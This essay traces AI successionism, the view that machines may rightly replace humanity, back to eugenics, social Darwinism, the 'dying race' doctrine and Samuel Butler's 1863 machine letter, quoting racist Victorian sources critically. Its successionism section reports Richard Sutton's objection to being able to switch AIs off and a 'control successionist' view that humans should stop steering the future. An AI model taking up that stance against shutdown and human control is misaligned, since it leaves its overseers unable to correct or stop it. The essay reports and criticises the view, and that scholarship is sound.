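# Social Darwinism, eugenics and the idea that machines should succeed humanity

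## What are social Darwinism, eugenics and successionism?

Successionism is the view that artificial intelligence (AI) should, or may rightly, take over from humanity, even if humans die out. The word dates from the 2020s. Critics say the idea is much older and descends from social Darwinism and eugenics, which took shape in the second half of the nineteenth century and held that inferior people should give way to better ones.

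Eugenics is the programme of improving human heredity by influencing who has children. Social Darwinism is a label, used mostly by opponents, for the view that competition between people or peoples rightly removes the weaker. Some people held both views, and popular histories tend to conflate them, but they can imply opposite government policies. Social Darwinists, as textbooks describe them, want the state not to interfere with the competition, while eugenicists think it is too slow or unreliable and want somebody to manage the result.

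### Eugenics

Francis Galton, an English scientist and a cousin of Charles Darwin, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 from Greek roots meaning "well born". The idea came from animal breeding. If breeders can improve cattle by choosing which animals mate, a society might improve its people in a similar way. Lester Frank Ward, an American sociologist, made this argument to the Biological Society of Washington in 1891. He said artificial selection had given humanity its most valuable plants and animals, and asked why it should not be applied to men and women. He hoped to "stamp out of the future all the wholly unworthy elements", though he later became a critic of eugenics. The economist Thomas Leonard (2009), in *Origins of the myth of social Darwinism*, defines eugenics as "planned social control of human heredity". The planning separates it from a mere belief that some families are better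 than others.

Positive eugenics encourages births among people whom its advocates judge superior, for instance through family allowances or propaganda for large families. Negative eugenics prevents births among people whom they judge inferior, through marriage bans, confinement in institutions or sterilisation. Either kind can be voluntary or forced. A state can press women to bear children they do not want, and a couple can freely decide against having any. Both kinds depend on somebody first ranking human beings by the worth of their heredity.

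Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907. Many other American states followed, and in 1927 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in *Buck v. Bell*. Under these laws doctors sterilised tens of thousands of people, many of them patients in state institutions whom officials had classed as insane or "feeble-minded". In Germany, the Nazi government passed its own sterilisation law in July 1933, and doctors there sterilised hundreds of thousands of people in little more than a decade. From 1939 the regime also killed disabled children and adults with gas, drug overdoses and starvation. Historians estimate that hundreds of thousands were killed in this way over the whole war. Strictly defined, eugenics means influencing who has children, so the murders went beyond it. Historians still treat the two together because both relied on the same ranking of lives and often involved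 the same doctors.

Support for eugenics extended well beyond the political right. Leonard's list of economists, social scientists and journalists who invoked it includes the economist Irving Fisher, the British socialist Sidney Webb, the feminist writer Charlotte Perkins Gilman and Herbert Croly of the *New Republic*. Many belonged to the American Progressive movement, which wanted experts and the state to reform the economy. They used eugenic arguments above all to justify laws that excluded certain workers and immigrants.

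### Social Darwinism

Almost nobody has claimed to be a social Darwinist. Geoffrey Hodgson (2024), in *Social Darwinism Revisited*, searched JSTOR, a database of academic journals, for the phrase and its equivalents in other languages. He found 126 articles or reviews from between 1877 and 1939 that used it, nearly always in criticism. Only 37 per cent were in English. His earlier search, in 2002, found only one author who used the term for his own position, Colin Wells, in a 1907 piece on eugenics.

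The phrase "social Darwinism" goes back at least to 1877, when Joseph Fisher used it in a history of Irish landholding, in a sense that Hodgson finds unclear. Émile Gautier, a French anarchist, made it the title of a tract in 1880. Gautier thought that Darwin's principles, correctly applied to human society, led to cooperation, and he applied the label to people who used Darwin to defend capitalist competition. Over the following decades, writers in France and Italy used it mainly to criticize advocates of race struggle, nationalism and war.

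The present meaning of "social Darwinism" is largely American and took shape between 1932 and 1944. The sociologist Talcott Parsons, who wanted to remove biology from sociology, broadened the term to cover any use of variation and selection to explain social change. In 1933 Bernhard Stern, a Marxist sociologist, applied it to William Graham Sumner, a Yale professor who had championed free markets. In *Social Darwinism in American Thought* (1944), the historian Richard Hofstadter treated the leading social Darwinists as Sumner and Herbert Spencer, the English philosopher who coined "survival of the fittest". Bannister describes two phases in Hofstadter's account: a defence of free-market capitalism and rugged individualism in the late nineteenth century, and defences of imperialism, racism and eugenics after 1896.

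The book sold very well, and the phrase spread with it. Leonard counts 49 articles and reviews in English that used the phrase from 1916 to 1943, and 4,258 from 1944 to May 2007. These counts exaggerate the increase because the database holds far more material for the later period. As a share of everything searched, usage still rose about eightfold, although Hofstadter had written that the doctrine was dead by the end of the First World War.

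Historians have disputed his account. Robert Bannister, in the preface to *Social Darwinism* (1988), asks readers to stop sorting people into social Darwinists and others, and to look at how the label was used in the debates of the time. Leonard's objections concern the two main examples, Spencer and Sumner. Spencer published his theory of evolution before Darwin's *Origin of Species* appeared. He also believed that people pass on to their children the improvements they make by effort, a theory associated with the French naturalist Lamarck and at odds with Darwin's reliance on chance variation. Sumner mentioned Darwin only a few times in his most important book. Both men opposed militarism, which the label had usually been used to attack. American businessmen of the period seldom appealed to Darwin and preferred to defend their fortunes with religion or the common good.

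Leonard attributes the mismatch to Hofstadter's own politics. Hofstadter favoured state planning over free markets and rejected biology as a guide to society. The Progressive reformers he admired had also favoured planning, but many of them embraced eugenics or racial theories. Hofstadter recorded this and called it "Darwinist collectivism", yet Leonard cannot find him calling any Progressive a social Darwinist. The insult came to be used for free-marketeers and was largely not applied to people who had wanted the state to control breeding. Hofstadter did conclude, however, that "nothing in Darwinism" inevitably made it "an apology for competition or force".

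Other scholars think the label refers to something real. O'Connell and Ruse's *Social Darwinism* (2021) is a philosophical history that treats it as a tradition running from Darwin and Spencer into American thought. Hodgson objects that they, like the historian Mike Hawkins, decide in advance what social Darwinists believed and then look for people who believed it. This method gives conflicting results. Hawkins counts Hitler as a consistent social Darwinist, whereas O'Connell and Ruse exclude him because he did not accept that humans evolved from other primates.

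Hodgson's criticism has force, but his own method is limited too, because a search for a phrase misses people who believed that weaker races ought to vanish but had no word for the belief. Leonard concedes that the label's late arrival does not prove that the view was absent, and Hodgson himself accepts that searching for ideas as well as words is legitimate. It seems safe to use "social Darwinism" as the name of a view, but much less safe to infer from the name that the people who held it formed a school or had learned it from Darwin. Few historians think that Darwin's theory either leads straight to such doctrines or has nothing to do with them.

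### Successionism

Writers on the subject credit the name "successionism" to Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has worked at the University of California, Berkeley. *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024) describes how humanity might die out without any machine rebelling. Companies automate one industry after another until mining, construction, manufacturing and freight can sustain a machine economy on their own, while industries that serve only people, such as farming and health care, wither. Critch thinks this could happen because a small but increasingly powerful minority of humans would be content to let it. He calls their attitude successionism "for lack of a better term", and narrowly defines a successionist as someone who foresees that AI will lead to human extinction within our lifetimes and accepts it.

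Critch puts the share of AI developers who feel this way at more than 1 per cent and perhaps as high as 10. He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, not on a survey, and he was worried enough to start a company partly to counter the trend, so the estimate deserves some caution. His list of motives is more useful. He says some of these people think humanity is wicked and deserves punishment. Others regard AIs as humanity's children, or would sacrifice humanity for a transhumanist future, in which technology carries people beyond their biological limits. But he also includes selfishness and shortsightedness, and compares these developers to tobacco companies and to oil executives who ignore global warming. Someone with those motives need not have any view on whether machines are better than people.

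The term "successionist" now mostly refers to people who make a moral case for AI replacing humanity, and no longer to those who would accept it out of selfishness or shortsightedness. The journalist Sigal Samuel, in *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (2026), describes successionists who believe that AIs could become our moral superiors and that we should therefore hand the world over to them, "even if that means we go extinct". Jan Kulveit, an opponent, writes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* of ideologies that present the replacement of humanity as desirable, heroic or inevitable. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some successionists explicitly oppose tormenting or destroying humans but remain open to a future in which digital species replace us, a qualification that critics sometimes omit.

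Like "social Darwinism", "successionism" began as an opponent's word, and some of the people it describes do not call themselves successionists. Historians have found almost no avowed social Darwinists, but several living people have argued under their own names that AI should succeed us. It can still be hard to tell whether a given writer is a successionist, because the claim has weaker and stronger versions, and Kulveit complains that defenders shift between them. The weak version is that some form of succession may one day happen and may even be desirable. The strong version, which can appall people who accept the weak one, is that whatever succession is likely to happen if nobody prevents it will be good.

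Successionist views also differ over what machines should take over. Control successionism is the view that humans should no longer steer the future. Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, gave an example in an interview that Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* relays from a press essay. He likened AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button for turning a child off when it misbehaves. He complained that people just assume we want to be able to control AIs. Milder forms of the view give little cause for alarm. For example, someone might want AI systems that nobody can bribe to take over certain tasks of government, with people still setting the goals. Critics are troubled by the version that holds that humans should not make the important judgements, perhaps not even about their own lives.

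Experiential successionism is the view that a world of AIs with no humans in it could be as good as ours or better. Suppose that over a couple of centuries people come to prefer artificial heirs to biological children, and the last human dies peacefully among machines that feel joy and grief, make music and care for one another. On this view, nothing important need have been lost. The view depends almost entirely on the machines having feelings, which nobody knows how to establish. When the same interviewer asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied that he did not think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". An experiential successionist would agree, but the remark expresses only part of the view, because it denies that human biology is special without claiming that an AI's life would be worth anything.

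A future could satisfy one view without satisfying the other. Humans might live comfortably for a million years under the rule of machines, which would satisfy a control successionist even though humans would still be the ones whose experiences matter. Or a human parliament might vote freely to let the species die out and leave the Earth to conscious AIs, in which case humans would have steered the future until they died out. A critic who likens successionism to eugenics has to say which view they mean, because taking away people's power to decide is a different wrong from planning a world without them.

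### What "ancestor" can mean

To call social Darwinism or eugenics the ancestor of successionism can mean three different things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

It can mean that later writers took the idea from earlier ones. The evidence for this is historical, such as citations, letters, records of who taught whom, and books that a writer is known to have read. Dates matter too, as does the possibility that two people had the same idea independently. Sumner's case shows the need for caution, because historians found Darwin in very few of his writings after generations of students had learned that he took a harsh doctrine from Darwin.

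The claim can also be that the arguments share premises, regardless of who read whom. One can test this by laying out each argument step by step and checking whether they depend on the same assumptions, such as that beings can be ranked by worth and that the lower ought to make room for the higher. Archival evidence can't settle this, even if it proves that one writer borrowed from another. Hofstadter pointed out that the anarchist Peter Kropotkin's reading of Darwin was as logical as Sumner's, although Kropotkin found cooperation where Sumner found competition. Their arguments had very little in common even though both could trace them to Darwin.

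Or the claim may be that the ideas affect people in similar ways, whatever their origins and logic, such as by giving some a justification for deciding that others should have no descendants. Testing this claim means looking at what happened, to whom, and whether they had a say. The evidence for eugenics is extensive and includes statutes, court judgments and hospital files. Successionism has no comparable record, because no government or company has yet acted on it as a declared policy, so comparing the effects of the two means comparing documented history with forecasts like Critch's.

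## How did the dying out of whole peoples come to be called progress?

Between 1864 and 1900, several British writers described the disappearance of whole peoples as a natural process from which humanity would gain. An older belief, which historians call the "dying race" doctrine, held that native peoples were bound to die out once Europeans arrived. Darwin's theory of natural selection seemed to explain why this would happen. The writers' argument had four steps: some peoples rank higher than others, peoples compete, the lower ones must lose, and humanity is better off as a result. Not all of them accepted every step, and they meant different things by "must".

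### The argument step by step

The earliest full version is Alfred Russel Wallace's *The Origin of Human Races and the Antiquity of Man* (1864). Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, read the paper to the Anthropological Society of London that March. Anthropologists were then arguing over whether the human races were one species or several, and Wallace thought natural selection could reconcile the two sides. Selection changes animals' bodies because a slow or sickly animal soon dies. But people share food, look after the sick and divide up work, and when winters get colder they make warmer clothes instead of growing fur. Wallace concluded that selection had stopped altering human bodies once our ancestors became social and intelligent, so the physical differences between races must be older than that.

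From then on, he thought, selection had acted on the mind. Tribes whose members cooperated, planned ahead and restrained their tempers would grow, and the others would "decrease and finally succumb". In his argument, sympathy therefore protects weak individuals within a tribe and, by strengthening the tribe, helps to destroy its rivals. Darwin called the paper "admirable" in *The Descent of Man* and built on it.

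Wallace assumed that Europeans ranked highest. He argued that the people of temperate countries had always been superior to those of the tropics because hard winters had made them hardier and more provident. As evidence, he noted that the great invasions of history had gone from north to south. But he also explained European conquests by European superiority, so his reasoning was partly circular.

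Other writers ranked peoples differently. Karl Pearson, a statistician at University College London, lectured in Newcastle in November 1900, after Boer forces had inflicted humiliating defeats on the British army in South Africa. Pearson (1900), in *National Life From the Standpoint of Science*, held that a people's worth lay in its hereditary "stock", which no education could improve. A showman can train a wolf to behave like a dog, he said, but its offspring gain nothing from the training. Winwood Reade, a novelist and traveller, was less sure that the ranking was permanent. In *Savage Africa*, about his journey through West Africa in 1862 and 1863, he called Africans thieves, liars and drunkards. But he thought continual mental exercise would bring them "the same progressive development as other people", though to a different degree. He likened African pupils who forgot their lessons to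 a gifted English schoolboy who becomes a farm labourer and loses his talents.

Wallace thought competition between peoples need not mean war. He compared Europeans overseas to European weeds, which had overrun North America and Australia by growing and multiplying faster than the native plants. Pearson counted competition for trade, food supplies and raw materials as part of the struggle, and thought war was only its crudest form.

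The writers differ most over why the peoples they considered lower must die out. Wallace predicted the "inevitable extinction" of "low and mentally undeveloped populations" that met Europeans, and named the native peoples of North America, Brazil, Tasmania, Australia and New Zealand. Darwin also predicted extinction in *The Descent of Man* (1871), reasoning that various checks always hold a population down, so one more cause of destruction, even a slight one, will make it shrink and eventually die out. He thought "savages" especially vulnerable because they resisted changing their habits.

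Darwin's most notorious sentence on the subject says that the civilised races will "almost certainly exterminate and replace throughout the world the savage races". Evolving Thoughts, a blog that examines myths about Darwin, complains that creationists often quote it as if he were recommending this. He was making a forecast while explaining why the gap between humans and apes looks so wide. Intermediate forms die out, and he expected the gap to grow when both the "savage" races and the great apes had gone. But he also ranked people, placing Africans and Aboriginal Australians closest to the gorilla.

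At the end of *Savage Africa*, Reade imagined Africans draining the continent's swamps and watering its deserts, and said they might "possibly become exterminated" by the work. He advised readers to look on this "with composure" because it illustrated "the beneficent law of Nature, that the weak must be devoured by the strong". His tone is flippant, with jokes about London tourists in the Sahara, so it is hard to know how seriously he meant it.

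Pearson turned the prediction into advice. He thought that white settlers who lived beside an "inferior" race would either become its masters or have children with it and lower the better stock. He preferred that they stay at home, but if they went, the "only healthy alternative" was to "completely drive out the inferior race", as he thought they had practically done in North America. He reasoned similarly about classes within Britain, fearing that the improvident were having too many children and the capable too few. He approved of Francis Galton's proposal for conscious social action on parentage, though he doubted that the country was ready for it. Publishers reissued the lecture in 1919 as number 11 of the Eugenics Laboratory Lectures, according to the Legacies of Eugenics project's *Pearson (1919) National Life from the Standpoint of Science*.

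Each writer also had his own idea of what humanity would gain from these extinctions. Wallace looked forward to a single race, every member of it equal to "the noblest specimens of existing humanity". Its people would respect one another's freedom so completely that government would disappear, and the earth would become a paradise. He credited Herbert Spencer's *Social Statics* with suggesting the paper. The paradise he predicted depended on natural selection continuing to improve the mind, but within a few years he had publicly concluded that selection could not fully explain moral, artistic and mathematical abilities (Smith, 1992, *Alfred Russel Wallace on Spiritualism, Man, and Evolution*).

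For Pearson, the gain was civilisation. He called the struggle between races a "fiery crucible out of which comes the finer metal" and said that progress would stop if the struggle did. Darwin was more cautious. In a passage that Fordham University reprints, he credited humanity's moral progress especially to wider sympathies, which had spread through habit, example, instruction and reflection. He also warned in the *Descent* that progress is "no invariable rule". He therefore accepted the first three steps but gave the last only qualified support.

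In *The Martyrdom of Man* (1872), Reade gave the most ambitious account of the gain, though he no longer foresaw extermination. He presented history as a series of sufferings from which later generations benefit. The book went through four editions in four years, according to Lyon's *William Winwood Reade*. Reade argued that there is really only "One Man" on earth, that individual people are his cells, and that a death is merely the bursting of a cell. On this view, harm to some people can benefit the only being that counts. He still wanted Europeans to conquer Asia and thought they should perhaps force "barbarous" peoples to work. But he expected Turkey, China, Morocco and Abyssinia to fill eventually with free and educated populations, and he wrote that famine, pestilence and war were "no longer essential". Towards the end of the book he addressed the "pure and radiant beings who shall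 succeed us on the earth", by whom he meant our descendants, in bodies that science had transformed. Samuel Butler had already applied Darwin's ideas to machines in 1863.

### Tasmania

Wallace included the Tasmanians among the peoples who, he wrote, were dying out "not from any one special cause" but from an unequal mental and physical struggle. Historians can identify specific causes. When the British settled the island in 1803, several thousand Aboriginal people lived there. During the 1820s settlers and their sheep spread over the best hunting grounds. Settlers, convicts and sealers killed Aboriginal people and abducted women and children. Aboriginal people attacked farms and killed more than 200 colonists.

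In 1828 the colony's governor, George Arthur, declared martial law, which let soldiers shoot Aboriginal people in the settled districts. Two years later he sent more than 2,000 soldiers and civilians across the island in a line to drive out those who remained, but they captured only two people. George Augustus Robinson, a government negotiator, then persuaded most of the survivors to surrender, and the authorities moved about 200 people to Flinders Island, off the north coast. Most of them died there, largely of influenza, pneumonia and tuberculosis, in cramped quarters far from their own country. In 1847 only 47 were left.

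Historians disagree over how many people died of violence and how many of disease, because records of the early years are poor. Disease might have killed many people even if the settlers had behaved well. But settlers and officials chose to take the land, declare martial law and confine the survivors on an island where they kept dying. Neither a difference in intelligence between the two peoples nor a law of nature explains any of this.

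Darwin visited Tasmania in 1836, decades before he wrote *The Descent of Man*. In his journal of the *Beagle* voyage he blamed the conflict there on "the infamous conduct of some of our countrymen", though he also thought the removal of the Aboriginal people was unavoidable. In the *Descent*, under his theory he had to count such conduct as one more check on a population, along with disease and changed habits. This is reasonable for a biologist explaining why a population shrinks, but it becomes misleading when a reader takes the decline as a judgment on the people who died.

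In *Dark Vanishings* (2003), the literary historian Patrick Brantlinger studied the "dying race" doctrine in writing from 1800 to 1930. He found that humanitarians and missionaries often accepted it as readily as people who wanted the land. Writers commonly blamed a people's own customs, such as infanticide or tribal warfare, so that it seemed to be destroying itself. Some published laments for peoples who were still alive. Brantlinger argues that the belief helped to bring about the extinctions people expected, because there seemed little point in protecting those whom everyone thought doomed.

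The prediction also failed, because those who called these peoples' decline a law of nature had mistaken a few terrible decades for a permanent trend. For generations Australians described Truganini, who died in 1876, as the last Tasmanian. But Aboriginal women had children with sealers on the islands of Bass Strait and with colonists elsewhere, and thousands of people in Tasmania now trace their descent from these women. Wallace's list had included the Māori, whom he called New Zealanders. The census counted about 42,000 Māori in 1896, near the lowest point of their numbers, and more than 880,000 in 2023.

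### Huxley's objection

The doctrine could be criticized even where its facts were right. Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known public defender, had long taught that evolution need not mean progress. *Future Perfect* (1999), a Washington Examiner essay on H. G. Wells, recounts how Huxley impressed this on the young Wells, who attended his lectures. Wells later gave his own answer to the problem Huxley raised.

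Huxley made his fullest case in his 1893 Oxford lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. He said that "fittest" misleads people because it sounds like "best", when in nature it only means best suited to the conditions of the moment. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, the fittest organisms there might be lichens and microscopic algae, and nobody would call that an improvement. The same objection applies to Wallace's example of European weeds. They did overrun Australia, but few people think they made its plants better.

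Huxley then argued that moral progress consists largely in resisting the struggle for existence. He thought a society improves when it restrains the strong, helps the weak and tries to fit "as many as possible to survive". He accepted that our moral feelings evolved, but pointed out that our cruel ones did too, and that a murderer follows nature as much as a philanthropist does. He concluded that knowing where a feeling came from cannot tell us whether to act on it.

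Wallace and Pearson had part of a reply to Huxley. Pearson accepted that love and sympathy had played a great part in human life and thought that science could explain why. As Wallace had argued, a tribe whose members help one another will beat a tribe whose members do not. So a defender could say that morality helps a people in its struggle with other peoples, and that Huxley was wrong to treat morality and the struggle as opposed. This might explain how people came to be kind to members of their own group, but it does not show that they should be kind only to them. Once people can recognise that strangers suffer too, they need a reason to ignore that suffering.

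Huxley gave a good reason to reject the struggle for existence as a moral guide, but he did not apply it to the people displaced in his own example of a colony. In the introduction he added in 1894, he compared a society to a garden, which survives only while a gardener keeps wild nature out. He imagined English colonists landing in Tasmania, clearing the native plants and animals, and bringing their own. He was thinking about how the colonists should treat one another, and he counted the native people as part of the wild nature that competes with the colony.

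### Moore's objection

G. E. Moore, a Cambridge philosopher, attacked the reasoning at a more basic level in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He argued that even if we know that one people has outlasted another, or that some way of living is more evolved, we can still sensibly ask whether this is good. If "good" meant "more evolved", the question would be pointless, like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore concluded that "good" cannot mean "more evolved", "surviving" or any other natural property, and he called the mistake of defining it this way the naturalistic fallacy.

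Moore's main example of evolutionary ethics was Spencer. According to Moore, Spencer used "more evolved", "higher" and "better" interchangeably, and so never gave a reason why what evolves later should be worth more. Moore admitted that Spencer was not consistent about this, since he also said that life is good only if it brings more pleasure than pain. If so, the value comes from the pleasure, and evolution can at most tell us how to get it. Moore also observed that "survival of the fittest" just means the survival of those fittest to survive. Biologists can discover what causes a species to spread, but this does not show whether its spread is good.

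Some philosophers doubt Moore's general argument. Two words can refer to the same thing without our knowing it, as "water" and "H₂O" did for centuries, so a question can seem open even when two properties are the same. This does little to help a defender of the "dying race" doctrine, who would still have to show that goodness and survival are the same property, as chemists showed that water is H₂O. The example of the lichens suggests that they are not.

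A better reply is to drop the appeal to nature and say that knowledge, art and good government are valuable in themselves, and that the replacement of some peoples by others has produced more of them. Moore's objection does not apply to this version, which openly makes a claim about what is good. Pearson came close to this argument when he said that the conquest of North America had produced "a good far outbalancing its immediate evil". But whoever argues this way has to show that the same good things could not have come about through trade or teaching, for instance, without the deaths. They must also explain why some people should have died and lost their land for the benefit of others. Pearson conceded that the struggle had been "painful and even terrible", but when he weighed the gain, he set against it only the "romantic sympathy" for Native Americans that Cooper's novels and Longfellow's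 poems had aroused.

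## Who first applied the idea to machines?

Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in his twenties living in New Zealand, appears to have published the first forecast that machines will evolve until they replace humanity as rulers of the earth. He made it in a letter headed *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius", which the Christchurch newspaper The Press printed on 13 June 1863. The comparison between inventions and living species is slightly older. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on the early history of self-reproducing machines, tentatively traces it to the American botanist Asa Gray, who imagined one boat giving rise to others like itself.

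Butler had read *On the Origin of Species* in New Zealand and admired it. In December 1862 The Press published a dialogue in which he explained natural selection through the example of the settlers' cats, which had multiplied and thinned out the quail, and would starve when the prey ran short. Darwin came across a copy and sent it to an editor, hoping to have it reprinted.

### The letter of 1863

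Butler begins by suggesting that all machines descend from the lever, much as animals descend from some first simple creature, and he compares the lever with the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship in the world. In his account, plants developed out of minerals, animals followed plants, and a "mechanical kingdom" had now appeared. The machines of 1863 were only its primitive early forms.

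In his account, usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection. People keep making the machines that serve them and stop making the others, so designs change from one generation to the next. He compares watches, which are much smaller than the clocks they descend from, to modern vertebrates that are smaller than their early relatives. He also compares the knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe to a vestigial organ, because it was once a broad foot that kept the hot pipe from marking the table. This part of the comparison holds up fairly well, since inventions do descend from earlier ones with changes. But people select machines for their own purposes, as breeders select cattle, and this gives no reason to expect that machines will come to serve themselves.

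Butler thought that machines were improving far faster than plants or animals, and that engineers were giving them more power to regulate themselves. He wrote that this power would be to machines "what intellect has been to the human race". He concluded that humans are making their own successors and that "in the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race".

He means inferior in self-control as well as in power. He says the machines will feel no jealousy, avarice or ambition, and that we shall look up to them as the height of what the wisest person could aim at. This argument is weak because self-control is a virtue in somebody who feels temptation, and a steam engine lacks jealousy only in the way that a stone does. Butler wove phrases from *Hamlet* into the passage, so he may not have meant it very earnestly.

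Butler expects humans to lose control to machines but not to die out. He thinks they will become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and will probably be better off than in their present "wild state". Machines will treat people kindly, he argues, because they will need them to build new machines, supply fuel and make repairs. He compares this to farm animals, which he says are happier on the whole because people eat meat.

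Butler argued that people were growing dependent on machines, with more of them every day "bound down as slaves" to tend them, and he thought it only a question of time before machines held supremacy. He therefore called for "war to the death", in which people would destroy every machine and return to humanity's primeval condition. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he said, that proved human servitude had already begun.

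Our dependence on machines does not show that they rule us. People would starve without wheat, but wheat does not govern them. Butler would need to show that machines have aims of their own and that we carry these out at the expense of ours. He had also said that machines depended on people at least as much as people depended on them.

### Machines as limbs

Two years later Butler, by then back in England, sent *The Press* a reply to his own argument, titled "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly "drunken night-work"). He wrote that machines are extra limbs, which people make outside their bodies, and that "a previous correspondent" was mistaken to treat them as living creatures that would triumph over us. The text is in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), a posthumous collection of his New Zealand writings.

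Samuel Butler described tools as additions to the human body, beginning with a stick. He argued that an ape that carried one grew used to standing upright, which freed its hands to handle more things, and that its mind developed through handling them. In his account, an umbrella is an organ for keeping dry, a pocket-book is part of its owner's memory, and a train is a foot that five hundred passengers can share. If Butler is right, machines cannot succeed humanity, because every improvement in them is an improvement in us.

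The essay still ranks peoples. Butler compares Chinese civilisation, which he thought had stopped inventing, to that of the ants, and he calls the life of "savage tribes" with few tools "scarcely human". But he attributes the difference to the tools and institutions that people are born among, which leaves much less room for the kind of fixed hereditary stock Pearson later believed in. He says the main varieties of humankind are the rich and the poor, since a rich man can attach a steamship to himself and a poor man cannot. He jokes that the Rothschilds are the most astonishing organisms the world has seen. He considers someone who commands a thousand horsepower "more highly organised" than someone who commands one, but does not think this makes him better. G. E. Moore later criticised Herbert Spencer for failing to make this distinction.

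### *Erewhon*

Butler put both theories into his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a traveller finds a people who punish illness and give criminals medical treatment. They have also destroyed most of their machinery, and the traveller translates the treatise that persuaded them to do it.

In the letter, Butler attributed a contented spirit to machines but did not ask whether they would be conscious. The treatise discusses this question in the chapter called *The Book of the Machines*. It argues that the earth was once a hot ball on which nobody would have expected minds to appear, and yet they did. A potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots towards the light, much as if it knew what it wanted. If such mechanical behaviour contains a little consciousness, advanced machines may have some too. If it contains none, conscious humans descend from wholly unconscious things, and conscious machines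 might do the same. The argument shows that nobody can rule out conscious machines just by pointing to the steam engines of 1872. It gives little reason to expect them, though, because oak trees also descend from unconscious matter and, as far as anyone can tell, are not conscious.

The treatise argues that the danger is the speed at which machines are changing, not any existing machine, and that people should check them while they still can. Cellarius had praised the machines' moral superiority, but the treatise says it will never be safe to rely much on "the moral sense of any machine". It admits that the remedy will hurt. Steam power has allowed the population to grow, and giving it up suddenly would be like doubling the number of people without any more food.

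Cellarius had said in his own voice that humans would be better off as the machines' domestic animals. In the next part of the treatise, *The Machines*, the writer attributes this opinion to other people, who "acquiesce in so dishonourable a future", and sets out their case at length. They argue that this future is ten thousand years or more away, so nobody alive need worry about it, and that it will come too gradually to wound anyone's pride. Most people, they say, will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing at a lower price, and it would be foolish to refuse a benefit merely because somebody else gains more from it.

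The Erewhonian writer answers them with a feeling, saying that the thought of anything superseding his race horrifies him as much as the thought that his remote ancestors were not human. He would lose all self-respect if he believed that even one of them was another kind of being. Butler accepted Darwin's theory and so believed that such ancestors had existed, which means that he rested the Erewhonians' decision on a premise he thought false. Someone who accepts evolution could still object to the rule of machines, for example because people have a claim to run their own lives whatever they descend from, but the writer does not make this argument. He simply asks the country to destroy three hundred years' worth of inventions.

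One opponent replies that machines are limbs. The one serious danger he sees is that machines, by making people's powers more equal and competition less severe, may let many persons "of inferior physique" survive and "transmit their inferiority to their descendants". This was eleven years before Galton coined the word "eugenics". Butler's character worries about heredity as the eugenicists would, though he suggests no control over who has children. He also ranks people by horsepower and finds that only millionaires have a full set of limbs, so Butler can hardly have meant him as a reliable guide.

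### Was Butler mocking Darwin?

Some reviewers thought the chapters on machines were meant to make Darwin look ridiculous. Butler denied this in a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872. He called the idea that machines would supplant humanity "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun". In the novel he had meant to show how easily a little ingenuity and distortion can make an absurd claim plausible. His target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Bishop Joseph Butler defended Christianity by arguing that it resembled the workings of nature. Samuel Butler had kept this secret partly because the novel was already heterodox enough and partly because an explanation would have spoiled the effect. In the *Preface to Second Edition*, dated 9 June, he repeated the denial publicly and alluded to an unnamed book that he accused of "specious misuse of analogy".

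Butler's denial is believable. In 1863 he was defending Darwin in The Press under the initials "A. M." against a critic he took to be the Bishop of Wellington, and the quarrel was still going on when his letter about machines appeared. There is more reason to doubt his account of the real target, because he gave it nine years after the letter to a man whose good opinion he wanted, and it explains only why he used the idea in *Erewhon*.

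Butler seems to have taken his theory that machines are extra limbs more seriously than his theory that they could supplant us, which he disavowed. In his 1901 preface to *Erewhon*, he wrote that the theory of limbs had led him to the theory of his later book *Life and Habit*, which he still believed "to be quite sound". His disavowal doesn't settle whether machines could supplant us.

### The colony and the language of race

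Butler was writing for settlers. The Canterbury Association, founded in England in 1848, had planned a settlement that would reproduce English class society with the Church of England at its centre. The literary scholar Jodie Matthews points out in *Being Cut Off from All One's Kind* (2012) that such schemes relied on acquiring land regardless of the claims of the people living on it.

Europeans had long applied the "dying race" doctrine to the Māori. *European ideas about Māori*, an article in New Zealand's online encyclopedia Te Ara, quotes Edward Markham, an English visitor of the 1830s. Markham blamed their decline on rum, blankets, muskets, tobacco and disease, and believed that the Almighty intended it.

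Fighting had resumed in Taranaki, in New Zealand's North Island, in May 1863, the month before the letter appeared. On 12 July, four weeks after the letter, British troops invaded the Waikato, the heartland of the Māori King movement, which resisted the sale of land to settlers. Readers in June may well have connected the letter's phrase "war to the death" with the conflict. But Christchurch is in the South Island, hundreds of kilometres from the fighting, and Butler mentions neither the war nor the Māori in the letter.

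Louis Chude-Sokei, a scholar of literature and Black culture, thinks that Butler's letter and novel are partly about race. Youngquist (2018), reviewing Chude-Sokei's *The Sound of Culture*, quotes his claim that replacing Butler's machines with "blacks" or "the colonized" reveals a meaning that "simply cannot be accidental". Chude-Sokei bases this claim on Butler's commitment to Darwinian views of race and culture. He also shows that people associated Black people with machines before and after Butler wrote. In 1835 the showman P. T. Barnum bought and exhibited Joice Heth, an elderly enslaved woman, whom he later advertised as an automaton. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* popularised the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. In *Les machines et l'éthique de la miscégénation* (2019), Chude-Sokei places Butler in a genre that grew out of fears of slave reprisals, colonial resistance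 and workers' revolts.

Butler uses the vocabulary of slavery, including "slaves", "servitude" and "bondage". The phrase "inferior race" is weaker evidence, because Victorians used "race" for almost any kind of thing. Butler uses it for humankind and, in the same letter, for clocks, which he imagines as "an extinct race".

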